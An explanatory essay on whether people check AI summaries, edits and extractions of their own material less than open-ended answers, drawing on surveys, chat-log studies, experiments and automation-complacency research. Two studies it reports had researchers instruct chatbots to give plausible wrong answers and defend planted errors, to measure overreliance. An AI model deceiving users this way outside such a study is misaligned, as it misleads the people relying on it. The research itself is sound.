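# Do people check AI output less when it only reworks material they supplied?

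## What counts as reworking a user's own material, and why might it be checked less?

People often give a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude their own material to rework, like a draft email, a contract, a spreadsheet or a recording of a meeting. They ask it to shorten the material, pull out the dates, turn it into a table or fix the grammar. At other times they only ask a question, and the chatbot has to come up with the answer. The output can be wrong in either case, but users might check reworked material less carefully because they supplied the facts in it.

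A *transformation task* is a task whose output should contain only what is in the *source*, meaning the text, data or recording the user supplied. Examples include summarizing, extracting, reformatting and light editing. In an *open-ended task*, the AI must supply facts, ideas or judgments that the source does not contain, as when someone asks it to explain a disease or suggest a name for a shop. In practice, a task is a transformation if a careful stranger with only the source could decide, for every statement in the output, whether it belongs there.

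The wording of a request is a poor guide to whether the user has supplied the material. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, lists "summarize this article" and "summarize dreyfus affair in a few sentences" under the same heading. The Dreyfus request comes with no source, so the system must supply the history itself. Another request in the list gives only an article's title and the television station that ran it. The system has to find that article first, and if it cannot, anything it writes is open-ended rather than a reworking of the article.

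Translation counts as reworking, since a good translation adds nothing to the source, but it does not fit the category neatly. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English must choose, sometimes with nothing in the source to go on. The person asking also often cannot read one of the two languages, in which case having the source on the screen is little help in checking the translation.

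Whether a request like "Improve this letter" counts as reworking depends on what the AI returns. If a tenant has written to a landlord about a broken boiler, shortening the sentences and fixing the spelling is light editing, but adding a sentence about the landlord's duty to make repairs within fourteen days introduces a legal claim. That claim is open-ended output, even though the tenant didn't ask for any. Similarly, a summary of three suppliers' quotes is a transformation, but a closing line that recommends one of them is a judgment, and the user should treat that line as open-ended even if the rest is not.

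Researchers who classify chat logs group requests differently, so few usage figures count exactly the tasks defined above. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) analyzed 1,193 public conversations and arrived at 57 types of request. They put creating and transforming content in one broad group and "information processing and synthesis" in another.

### How common these tasks are

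Pew Research Center's *Workers’ experience with AI chatbots in their jobs*, published in February 2025, found that 52% of US workers who had used a chatbot on the job had used it to edit written content, and 40% to summarize documents or meetings. In the same group, 57% had used one for research and 47% to draft documents or other text. This group is fairly small, as only 16% of all workers used chatbots at work at least a few times a month.

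The group has grown since. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work in February 2026. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly that summer, and Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported the polling company Gallup's second-quarter figure as 52%. The surveys asked different questions, so the three figures can't be read as a trend. Gallup also found that writing and editing was the most common use, at 51% of AI users, but that category includes both editing existing text and composing new text.

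Chat logs come closer to separating requests to rework text from requests to create it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over conversations from consumer accounts, 1.5 million of them according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing messages were requests to modify the user's text rather than create something new, according to a passage of the study reprinted in National Review. If the proportion is the same at work, a little over a quarter of work messages were requests to rework supplied text.

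That two-thirds estimate is generous because it includes tasks that can require more than reworking the user's material. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* breaks it down into editing and critiquing, translation, and generating arguments or summaries. A critique requires the system's own judgment, and an argument may require new facts.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that classifiers assign more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the job task "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task. Their explanation is that most editing is part of a larger piece of work, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. The count of editing requests may therefore be about right, but it doesn't show what the edited text is for,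 and a changed figure matters more in a legal draft than in a newsletter.

The share also depends heavily on whose conversations researchers look at. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the same labels to three public chat collections. "Editorial & Formatting" applied to 17.2% of LMSYS, 24.6% of WildChat and 38.2% of ShareGPT. The labels overlap, and "Content Generation" applied to more than half of each collection, so many of the editing requests probably asked for new material too.

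Newer data from the companies is consistent with this but doesn't establish an exact share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to use ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, a category that includes editing. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, studied nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. They list "Review and Refinement" among the four main uses in non-routine cognitive work, along with partial drafting, brainstorming and looking things up. Their sample leaves out Gemini Notebook and Google Workspace, the company's office software, so it probably misses much of the summarizing that people do inside their own documents. Taken together, the evidence suggests that transformation tasks are a substantial minority of what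 people do with chatbots, and a larger one at work than at home.

### Two senses of "own material"

None of these counts separates text the user wrote from text the user only pasted in. This difference could greatly affect how much users check the output.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California who uses a chatbot to clean up her messages to parents. She scribbles a note, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, rereads the result and asks for another edit if it isn't quite right. Because she knows what she meant, she would have a fair chance of noticing if the chatbot changed the date of a school trip, even without going back to her note.

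Another request in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* is for a summary of a TED Talk. A student who asks for this may have watched the talk and want notes on it, or may want to avoid watching it. In the second case, the student supplied the material but has no memory of it to compare with the summary, and would have to go to the recording to check the facts.

Uploads are common enough for this to be a practical concern. According to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), 38% of school requests to Gemini include an attachment. But an attachment might be the student's own essay, a chapter the student has never opened, or a photograph of an algebra problem, which is an open-ended task. There is also plenty of material that users know only partly, such as a report they wrote three years ago or a meeting they attended while answering email.

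When users call material their own, they may mean that they know what it contains or only that they provided it. They have some reason to expect a mistake to stand out only if they know the contents, and whether familiarity helps people notice errors has to be tested experimentally.

### Faithfulness, factuality and three kinds of error

An invented example shows what can go wrong even when every necessary fact is in the source. The manager of a clinic writes this memo:

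> The booking system will be down on Tuesday from 7 a.m. until about noon. We expect to reopen online booking that afternoon, provided the supplier finishes its tests. Patients can phone as usual. Please do not enter appointments in the old system after 5 p.m. on Monday, because the new system will not carry them over.

An AI system returns this summary:

> The booking system will be down on Tuesday morning for a security upgrade. Online booking will reopen that afternoon. Patients can phone as usual.

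The phrase "for a security upgrade" is an *unsupported addition*, a statement in the output that the source does not support. Many people call this a hallucination. The second sentence is a *distortion*, which changes the meaning of a statement in the source, here by turning a conditional expectation into a promise. The missing warning about Monday evening is an *omission*, something important in the source that the output leaves out. The omission is probably the worst of the three for the clinic's staff, because anyone who relies on the summary may enter appointments that then vanish.

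All three are failures of *faithfulness*, the agreement of the output with the source. *Factuality* is the agreement of the output with the world, and an output can have one without the other. If the supplier really is installing a security upgrade, the addition is true but still unfaithful, because nothing in the memo supports it. If the manager wrote "Tuesday" but meant "Wednesday", a faithful summary would repeat the mistake, and comparing the summary with the memo would not reveal it. Faithfulness is the standard for a transformation task, but a user who needs the truth may also have to check that the source is correct.

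*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) set out an influential version of these ideas. It counts a summary as hallucinated if the input document does not support some part of the text. It separates *intrinsic* hallucinations, which use terms from the document but misrepresent it, from *extrinsic* ones, which are not based on it at all. These correspond roughly to distortions and unsupported additions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both types with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination. The article does not mention Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, so a sentence about them is an extrinsic hallucination, and a reader with only the article cannot tell whether that sentence is true.

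This scheme does not cover omissions. A missing warning is not a stretch of text, so a hallucination rate based on the 2020 definition would count the clinic summary's addition and distortion but not the omission. Omissions are also harder to look for. A reader can find additions and distortions by checking each statement in the summary against the source, but finding an omission means going through the whole source and checking whether each important point appears in the summary.

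### What the suspicion about checking claims

The worry that people trust reworked material too much combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people check this output less than open-ended output. The second is that it is wrong often enough to matter. The third is that checking it less is a mistake, which does not follow from the first two alone.

To see why, we need two more quantities. The *checking rate* is the share of outputs that users compare with the source. If an open-ended answer has no source, the nearest equivalent is comparing it with an outside reference. Rereading the output alone does not count, because it will catch a clumsy tone but can miss errors in text that reads well, such as the clinic summary. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that people find when they do check.

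Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *c* the checking rate and *d* the detection rate. If users check faulty and sound outputs equally often, and each faulty output has one error, the share of outputs whose error gets past the user is

*e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of summaries contain an error, users check 30% of them, and a check finds half of the errors. Out of 100 summaries, 8.5 errors get through. Suppose also that 30% of open-ended answers contain an error, users check 60% of them, and a check finds a third of the errors. Out of 100 answers, 24 errors get through. Users in this example check summaries half as often but miss far fewer errors in them, so a low checking rate doesn't by itself mean that more errors get through.

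A check is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × (the loss from an uncaught error) is greater than the time and effort needed to compare the output with its source. If an uncaught error wastes an hour, then on the numbers above it is worth spending up to three minutes checking a summary and up to six checking an open-ended answer. Three minutes is plenty for the clinic memo but far too little for a forty-page contract, though an error in a contract may cause a much greater loss, which could justify a longer check.

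The intuitive reason to check transformation tasks less is that errors seem less likely, so *e* is lower. The system only has to carry over facts it has been given. This looks like clerical work, closer to sorting a column than to giving advice, and people do not usually check a sorted column for changed entries. If errors really are rarer in such work, each check catches fewer of them and is worth less.

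If effort were the only factor, however, users would check reworked material more often than other answers, because they already have the source. They can check a summary of a memo against the memo itself, but to check an answer about tax law they must first find a reliable authority, and they may not know when to stop looking.

Both arguments are reasonable but support opposite conclusions, so only evidence about what people do can decide between them. Error rates also vary a good deal between kinds of reworking. The argument that checking takes little effort is weakest where people rely on summaries most. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract usually wants to avoid reading it, but checking the summary fully for omissions requires reading the contract.

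## Do people check reworked material less than other AI output?

People often use reworked material without comparing it with the source, but there is no good evidence yet that they check it less than other AI output. None of the studies below varies the type of task while keeping the stakes and the AI's error rate the same. Some compare tasks that differ in several ways, and others look at only one kind of task. The best support for the idea that people check reworked material less comes from their own explanations, in which a few describe summaries or light edits as too simple to need much thought.

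### Comparisons between kinds of task

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three occasions of using it, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. Participants were asked, yes or no, whether they had done any critical thinking for each example, and they said yes for 555 (59%).

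The researchers sorted the examples into Creation, Information and Advice groups. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of critical thinking while the other factors stay the same. Neither Information nor Advice differed significantly from Creation. Their coefficients were 0.32 and 0.12, both in the direction of more critical thinking.

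Confidence in the AI mattered much more. Participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the AI could do the task, and each extra point halved the odds of critical thinking (coefficient -0.69). A worker with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 43% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI. Participants' general trust in AI had no significant association with critical thinking once the model included these ratings, which suggests that people judge the AI task by task.

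The three task groups do not separate transformation tasks from open-ended ones, so the result for task type is weaker evidence against the suspicion than it looks. The Information group includes summarizing, searching for a fact and learning about a new topic. The Advice group includes both improving a text and getting guidance on a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that workers thought critically about 45% of summaries and 75% of searches. If the Information group held equal numbers of each, its average would be 60%, almost the same as for the whole survey, and would hide the large difference between the two tasks.

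The regression also controls for confidence in the AI, which may remove the effect in question. The main reason to expect less checking of reworked material is that people trust the AI more to get it right. If confidence explained the whole effect, the coefficient for task type would be about zero even if the groups separated the tasks perfectly.

Two other coefficients suggest that people might think harder about some reworked material. Participants reported more critical thinking when they were more confident that they could do the task themselves (0.26 per point) and that they could evaluate the output (0.31 per point). Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten their own letter could usually do it themselves and knows what the letter is supposed to say, so they might pay more attention to the result than to an answer about an unfamiliar subject. However, Lee and colleagues say that their analysis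 of these associations does not establish causes.

Critical thinking also includes much more than checking. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing output with outside sources, but 30 described writing or revising prompts and 45 described adjusting the style of the result. A worker who worded a request carefully and then pasted in the summary unread could truthfully have reported thinking critically. The 59% therefore probably overstates how often people compared anything with a source.

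Evidence from chat logs doesn't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, used automated classifiers to look for 11 kinds of user behavior in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of these conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in these conversations than in the others, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. But they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

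Users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to keep refining the work when there was an artifact, so leaving sooner does not by itself explain why they checked less. Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning far more in conversations with that kind of refinement. Something else about artifacts, or about the tasks that lead to them, seems to go with less checking.

Artifacts are a poor proxy for transformations. If someone asks Claude to code a simple game, the result is an artifact, but the task is open-ended. If someone pastes in a report and Claude condenses it to three sentences in the chat, the task is a transformation, but there may be no artifact. The 3.7-point gap could come entirely from people who asked for new code or documents.

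Logs also miss the most natural way to check a transformation, which is to look at the original in another window. Users who doubt an open-ended answer may instead ask Claude where a figure came from, and that leaves a trace in the conversation. Logs could therefore show less checking of transformations even if people checked them more. Anthropic raises a similar problem with artifacts, noting that users may run code or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. It also suggests that factual precision may matter less in some artifact tasks, such as designing an interface. The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who paste in a document, take the summary and leave, who may be the ones who check least.

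An experiment can control more of this. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities to do a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan with a chatbot. They planted errors in its answers to all three tasks and instructed it to stand by them if anyone objected. The summary reworks an existing article, while the other two tasks are open-ended, so the experiment seems to provide the comparison we need.

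| Task | What participants could check against | Planted errors | How the score works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | Their own common sense | A wrong ranking, with plausible reasons for it | How much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it, scaled to the range of scores in the group |
| Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | The article, but no search engine | 11 altered details | Share of the 11 errors that remained in the participant's summary |
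| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | The web | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 errors that remained in the plan |

Liu and colleagues plot the distribution of scores for each task on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more overreliance. These plots show how much participants differed within a task. They can't show whether people relied on the chatbot more for the summary than for the trip, because the same score means different things in different tasks.

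The quiz is the clearest case. The researchers first measured how far each participant's ranking was from an expert ranking, on average per item, with and without the chatbot. They then took the difference between the two and rescaled it:

score = (difference − smallest difference in the group) ÷ (largest difference − smallest difference).

Suppose the smallest difference in the group is −1, meaning that one person did better with the chatbot, and the largest is 3. A participant whose ranking was equally good with and without the chatbot has a difference of 0 but still scores 0.25. If one other person's difference had been 7, the same participant would have scored 0.125. The quiz score therefore measures where a person falls in the group's range and can't be read as a share of errors accepted.

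The scores for the summary and the trip are hard to compare, even though both are shares of planted errors, because a participant can avoid an error without noticing it. Someone who leaves the function of sneezing out of their summary also leaves out the false detail about it, and someone who doesn't list a museum can't list the wrong price for it. How often this happens depends on how much the finished work has to cover, which differs between the two tasks.

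The two tasks also required different checks. In the summary task, participants could catch an error, such as the chatbot changing what a sneeze flushes out from "particulates" to "cells", by comparing the summary with the original article on the same screen. In the trip task, they had to search the web for each price or location. Even if people had kept twice as many errors in one task as in the other, we could not tell whether they had checked less or the errors were harder to find.

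The study is more useful for what it shows within each task. The researchers recorded mouse movements, scrolling, copying and typing, then looked for patterns linked to high or low scores. In the summary task, people who kept more errors tended to scroll quickly through the page and paste in a long block of text. One of them reported that "after a rough review, the summary content is basically consistent with the article." In the trip task, people who kept more errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while more careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Some people copied with little review in both the summary task, which reworked supplied material, and the open-ended trip task. The study gives no reason to think this problem was worse in the summary task.

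### How often people go back to the source

Other studies measure how often people check one kind of output, without comparing it to an open-ended task. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), the largest such experiment, asked 917 people a total of 8,253 questions about short news and history videos. A typical question was which gallery the thieves broke into during the 2025 Louvre robbery. Each answer was in one of three videos on the screen. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos.

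This is close to extraction, because the answer should come from a source that both the person and the AI have. But the participants had not chosen the videos or seen them before, so the experiment is more like asking about an unread attachment than about one's own notes.

Participants who had the AI assistant used only the assistant before 42% of their answers, watched the relevant part of the video without using the assistant before 26%, and did both before about a quarter. So when they used the assistant, they relied on it alone roughly three times in five. They were free to work however they liked and could open the right video with one click, although finding the right moment in it took longer.

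Relying on the AI was sensible as long as it was accurate. With the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes, participants who had a helpful assistant and skipped the relevant passage saved time and still got about 85% of answers right. Participants who watched the passage without an assistant got 86%.

In the last of three rounds, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to give plausible wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% among participants who had not watched the relevant passage, but those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points lower than people without an assistant. Participants who had not watched the passage gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so people who had not checked showed little sign of knowing they were at risk.

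Some participants became suspicious. For short videos, people asked the AI first and then watched the relevant passage for 7.9% of answers with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. These figures are low, but they don't count people who watched the passage first and could compare the AI's answer with what they remembered.

People also used the AI alone more often as the rounds went on, by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for longer ones. That fits people's well-known tendency to monitor reliable machines less closely. A checking rate measured in the first few minutes of an experiment may therefore overstate how often people check a tool they use every day.

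The participants were paid online workers who lost nothing if they got an answer about the Louvre wrong, and many might have been more careful with a contract. Still, the experiment shows that having the source on the same screen is not enough to make people look at it. This weakens the argument that people will check reworked material more because they already have the source. It doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how often the same people would have checked an answer that they had to look up elsewhere.

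In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, an AI system that helps with systematic literature reviews, which gather and combine the existing research on a question. The system drafts a report from papers the user has selected and uploaded, and the user must approve it before exporting it. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 participants rated how much they trusted its summaries without additional human checking. The average was 3.02 on a five-point scale, the lowest for any positively worded statement, but 35% gave a 4 or a 5.

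The participants were mostly students and researchers in software engineering, who presumably knew that a literature review has to be accurate, but about a third of them were fairly comfortable with an unchecked summary. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more (a modest correlation of 0.30). This makes sense, because a thorough check would use up much of the time saved.

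These ratings measure how much people say they trust the summaries, which may not predict whether they check them. CoSLR requires users to approve each stage, but clicking approve doesn't show that they have read the text. The survey also had no question about trust in unchecked open-ended output, such as the research questions the system proposes, so we can't tell whether 3.02 is unusually low or high for AI output in general.

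General surveys suggest that much AI output goes unchecked, whatever the task. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. It also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. Both figures count people rather than outputs, so neither is a checking rate in the sense used here. An employee who usually checks could still be in the 66%, and someone who checks every contract but no emails might or might not say that they verify content "regularly".

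The number is even lower for search engines. Pew Research Center found from browsing data that people clicked a link inside an AI search summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. A search summary condenses sources, but the user hasn't supplied them and may never have heard of them. Many people also search for things that hardly matter, like an actor's age, and have no reason to click. The figure shows that links alone prompt very little checking, but it doesn't show how people treat a summary of their own report.

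### Why people skip the check

People's explanations fit the original suspicion better than any of these rates do. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 55 of the 319 participants said they had not thought critically about a task because it was trivial or unimportant. The researchers' two examples are summarizing meeting minutes and writing social media posts, though the second is an open-ended task. Another participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and knew it could do this easily, wrote, "I just never thought about it, as critical thinking didn't feel relevant."

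One explanation is that an error in the minutes seemed unlikely to do much harm because they were thought unimportant, while the other is that the passage seemed too easy for an error to be likely. Either belief, if true, is a good reason to skip a check. But minutes can matter a great deal when two departments later disagree about what they decided, and making a passage more professional can turn "we hope to deliver in May" into "we will deliver in May".

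Two other participants assumed that the AI's output would always accurately reflect the data it referred to. This belief in the AI's faithfulness, rather than its factuality, is probably the belief that matters most for transformation tasks. Someone can know that chatbots invent facts and still assume that they copy correctly. The researchers coded 83 participants as trusting or relying on the AI in ways that discouraged critical thinking, but some of them trusted it to answer factual questions, so the count doesn't show how common the narrower belief is.

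Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with hallucinations, and one participant expressed the same idea more directly. This person considered their own use fairly safe because they only had the AI shorten or rearrange text they had written themselves. If they didn't like the result, they discarded it or kept only parts of it. They did review the output, but deciding whether they liked it is not the same as comparing it with the original.

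Another participant had not known about hallucinations until they saw an example in the survey. They were alarmed, "especially because I had a lot of texts summarized," and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether. This suggests they had not been worried about the summaries before. The survey results don't include how many people felt the same way, and participants weren't asked to compare summaries with other uses.

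In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) watched 14 people use a chatbot that answered questions from the emails, files and calendars of a fictitious company. Participants first used an ordinary chat window, then a version that also showed the documents behind each answer. They were generally less likely to check a response when the prompt "felt" simple enough. The researchers describe this feeling as inconsistent and often mistaken. They don't report how many checks people made.

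One request in that study was harder than it seemed. Participants had to ask the chatbot who a particular employee was, but some employees shared a name, and the chatbot kept treating them as one person. Ten of the 14 participants spotted the mistake when they looked at the files. Each fact in the answer was in some document, so the answer would have looked right to anyone who checked the facts one at a time without noticing whom they were about.

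All of the tasks in the VizCopilot study involved condensing or retrieving material that the company already had. Within this one broad kind of task, checking varied with how simple the request felt. Whether a request seems simple or difficult may therefore matter more to users than whether the output is reworked or open-ended. If so, they would check a summary of a complicated contract more than an answer to a simple geography question, even though only the summary reworks existing material. People might still check reworked material less on average, because more of those requests seem simple.

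Hong's interviews with university students, reported in *When AI Output Becomes “Good Enough”*, also point this way. Students were more likely to question and verify AI output when doing complex writing or research. They were more pragmatic about quick summarization and coding, where they cared about efficiency and convenience. The summarization result fits the suspicion that people check reworked material less, but coding often means creating something new, so the students may just have spent less effort on quick jobs than on complex ones. Hong describes tendencies without giving counts and doesn't say how many students took part.

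People also check more carefully when the work is important. In the survey of knowledge workers, 116 of the 319 participants said fear of bad consequences had motivated their critical thinking. One, a pharmacist, used ChatGPT to help write professional development records and double-checked them because a mistake could have led to suspension. In the German-speaking sample, 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, such as whether they were making an important decision.

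Differences in stakes are a problem for any comparison based on everyday use. If people mostly give AI their unimportant emails to tidy up and ask it open-ended questions about their health, they will rightly check the emails less. That difference would come from the stakes, so it wouldn't show whether supplying the text makes people careless. Reworking tasks can also have high stakes. A doctor signing a note that an AI drafted from a recorded consultation may check it far more than someone would check a newsletter summary.

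Lack of time or ability also keeps people from checking. In the same survey of knowledge workers, 44 participants said they had no time for critical thinking, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota. Another 58 described difficulty inspecting the AI's responses, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and one of them gave translation as an example. Time pressure seems likely to affect both kinds of task, but lack of knowledge should be a bigger obstacle with open-ended answers, because people often have nothing at hand to compare them with.

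Many people do check reworked material, and some know what to look for. One participant in the survey by Lee and colleagues checked that a summary had taken all of the information into account. Another looked for irrelevant content that the AI had added to a letter and checked "if it changed up my main point". A former auditor who had ChatGPT summarize her past work for her résumé noticed that some of the output didn't apply to her role or even to the country she had worked in.

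A few people trust summaries less than other output. A participant in the VizCopilot study said, "I just don't trust a summary," and wanted the chatbot to point to the file that contained the answer instead. Such examples rule out the strongest version of the suspicion, that it never occurs to people to look for errors in reworked material. There are too few of them to show which attitude is more common.

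### What a direct comparison would take

The quickest way to learn more would be to reanalyze existing data. Participants in the survey of 319 workers assigned each of their examples to one of nine task types, which the researchers later combined into three groups. The nine types include summarizing a text, improving a text, searching for a fact and learning about a topic. Researchers could compare the first two with the last two, with and without controlling for confidence in the AI. If a gap appeared only without that control, that would suggest that people think less about reworked material because they trust the AI more with it.

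Such an analysis would still depend on what people remembered about tasks with different stakes, and "critical thinking" would still include much more than checking. A proper test would be an experiment that gives everyone the same output and varies only its apparent origin.

Researchers could give all participants the same 300-word text about the rules for renting out a flat, with the same three planted errors and the official guide one click away. They would tell half the participants that the AI had condensed the guide, and the other half that it had written the text from its own knowledge and that the guide was there for reference. Everyone would lose the same amount of money for each error they missed. The researchers would measure the share of people in each group who opened the guide and compared it with the text. If each person judged one text, the experiment would need about 385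 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the checking rate from 60% to 50%. That is far more people than in the study with three tasks and planted errors, but fewer in total than in the video experiment.

Both groups can check the text equally easily, so this design deliberately removes one real difference between the two kinds of task. It would show whether people check less when they believe the AI has only reworked a source. A third group could receive the text as the AI's own answer without the guide, and would have to find a reliable reference themselves, as people usually do with open-ended answers. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the effort of finding a reference discourages checking. If that effort reduced checking more than the belief that the text was only a summary did, people in ordinary life would check reworked material more often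 than other output, even though they trusted it more.

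## When do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

People often watch a machine closely at first, then less and less as it keeps working. In the video experiment described above, participants relied on the AI assistant alone more often as the rounds went on. Psychologists studied this tendency in simulated cockpits long before chatbots existed, and they distinguish two problems. *Automation complacency* is monitoring a usually reliable automated system less closely than its failures warrant, as when a pilot stops looking at the fuel gauge because the autopilot has always managed the fuel. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a warning light, even though every gauge looks normal.

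After fifty AI summaries that seemed fine, either could lead someone to use the next one without opening the source. But skipping the check could also be a sensible way to save time. To tell whether it is, we need to know how often the machine fails and how long a check takes.

### The cockpit experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

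After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than participants whose routine regularly changed in reliability. The changes may have reminded the second group that the routine could fail. The constant levels included a low one, so it seems to matter how steady the reliability is, as well as how high.

When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So they were able to see the failures, but they missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention.

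In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 student volunteers for automation bias in a basic flight simulator. One group had only the flight instruments, and the other had the same instruments plus an imperfect automated aid. The aid made volunteers worse at using the instruments. Volunteers with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without it, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

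Researchers in this field separate two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows an alert or instruction that is wrong. In the clinic example, "omission" instead meant something important that a summary left out. That kind of omission can lead to an omission error, as when a manager fails to warn staff about Monday evening because the summary didn't mention it.

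*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The competition for attention matters for reworked documents because people who ask for a summary usually have other things to do, and often ask for that reason.

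### Rare errors are easy to miss

Complacency mainly makes people look less often. The *low-prevalence effect* makes them miss more when they do look, if what they are looking for is rare. It was found in research on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

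Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in 10% of images or fewer.

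People can miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and start to answer too quickly, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and identified mind wandering as the main reason for missing the rare ones.

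The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also made them report more targets that weren't there. Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still affected them more than its reward did.

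This means that people checking AI output may catch a smaller share of its errors as the AI improves. A user who finds half of the errors when they are common may find fewer than half when they are rare, even if the user still compares every output with its source.

### When is a check worth it?

The first section gave a rule for when a check is worthwhile. The same rule in dollars is that checking pays when

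*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the output contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that a check finds it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is now the cost of a check instead of the checking rate.

Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI system copy the totals from suppliers' invoices into a spreadsheet, and 5% of the entries contain a serious error. Each uncaught error costs $200. Checking an entry costs $5 of the bookkeeper's time and finds 80% of the errors. A check therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, which is $3 more than it costs.

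Now suppose the bookkeeper believes that only 1% of the entries are wrong. A check then seems to be worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60, which is less than the $5 it costs, so the bookkeeper stops checking and loses an average of $3 per invoice without noticing. With these costs, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above $5 ÷ (0.8 × $200), or about 3.1%. Believing the rate is 1% when it is actually 5% is therefore enough to end all checking.

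Because of the low-prevalence effect, *d* may fall along with *p*. If the bookkeeper finds only half of the errors because they are rare, a check is worth exactly $5 and no longer saves anything. Rarity can therefore make checking less worthwhile both because there are fewer errors to find and because people are worse at finding them.

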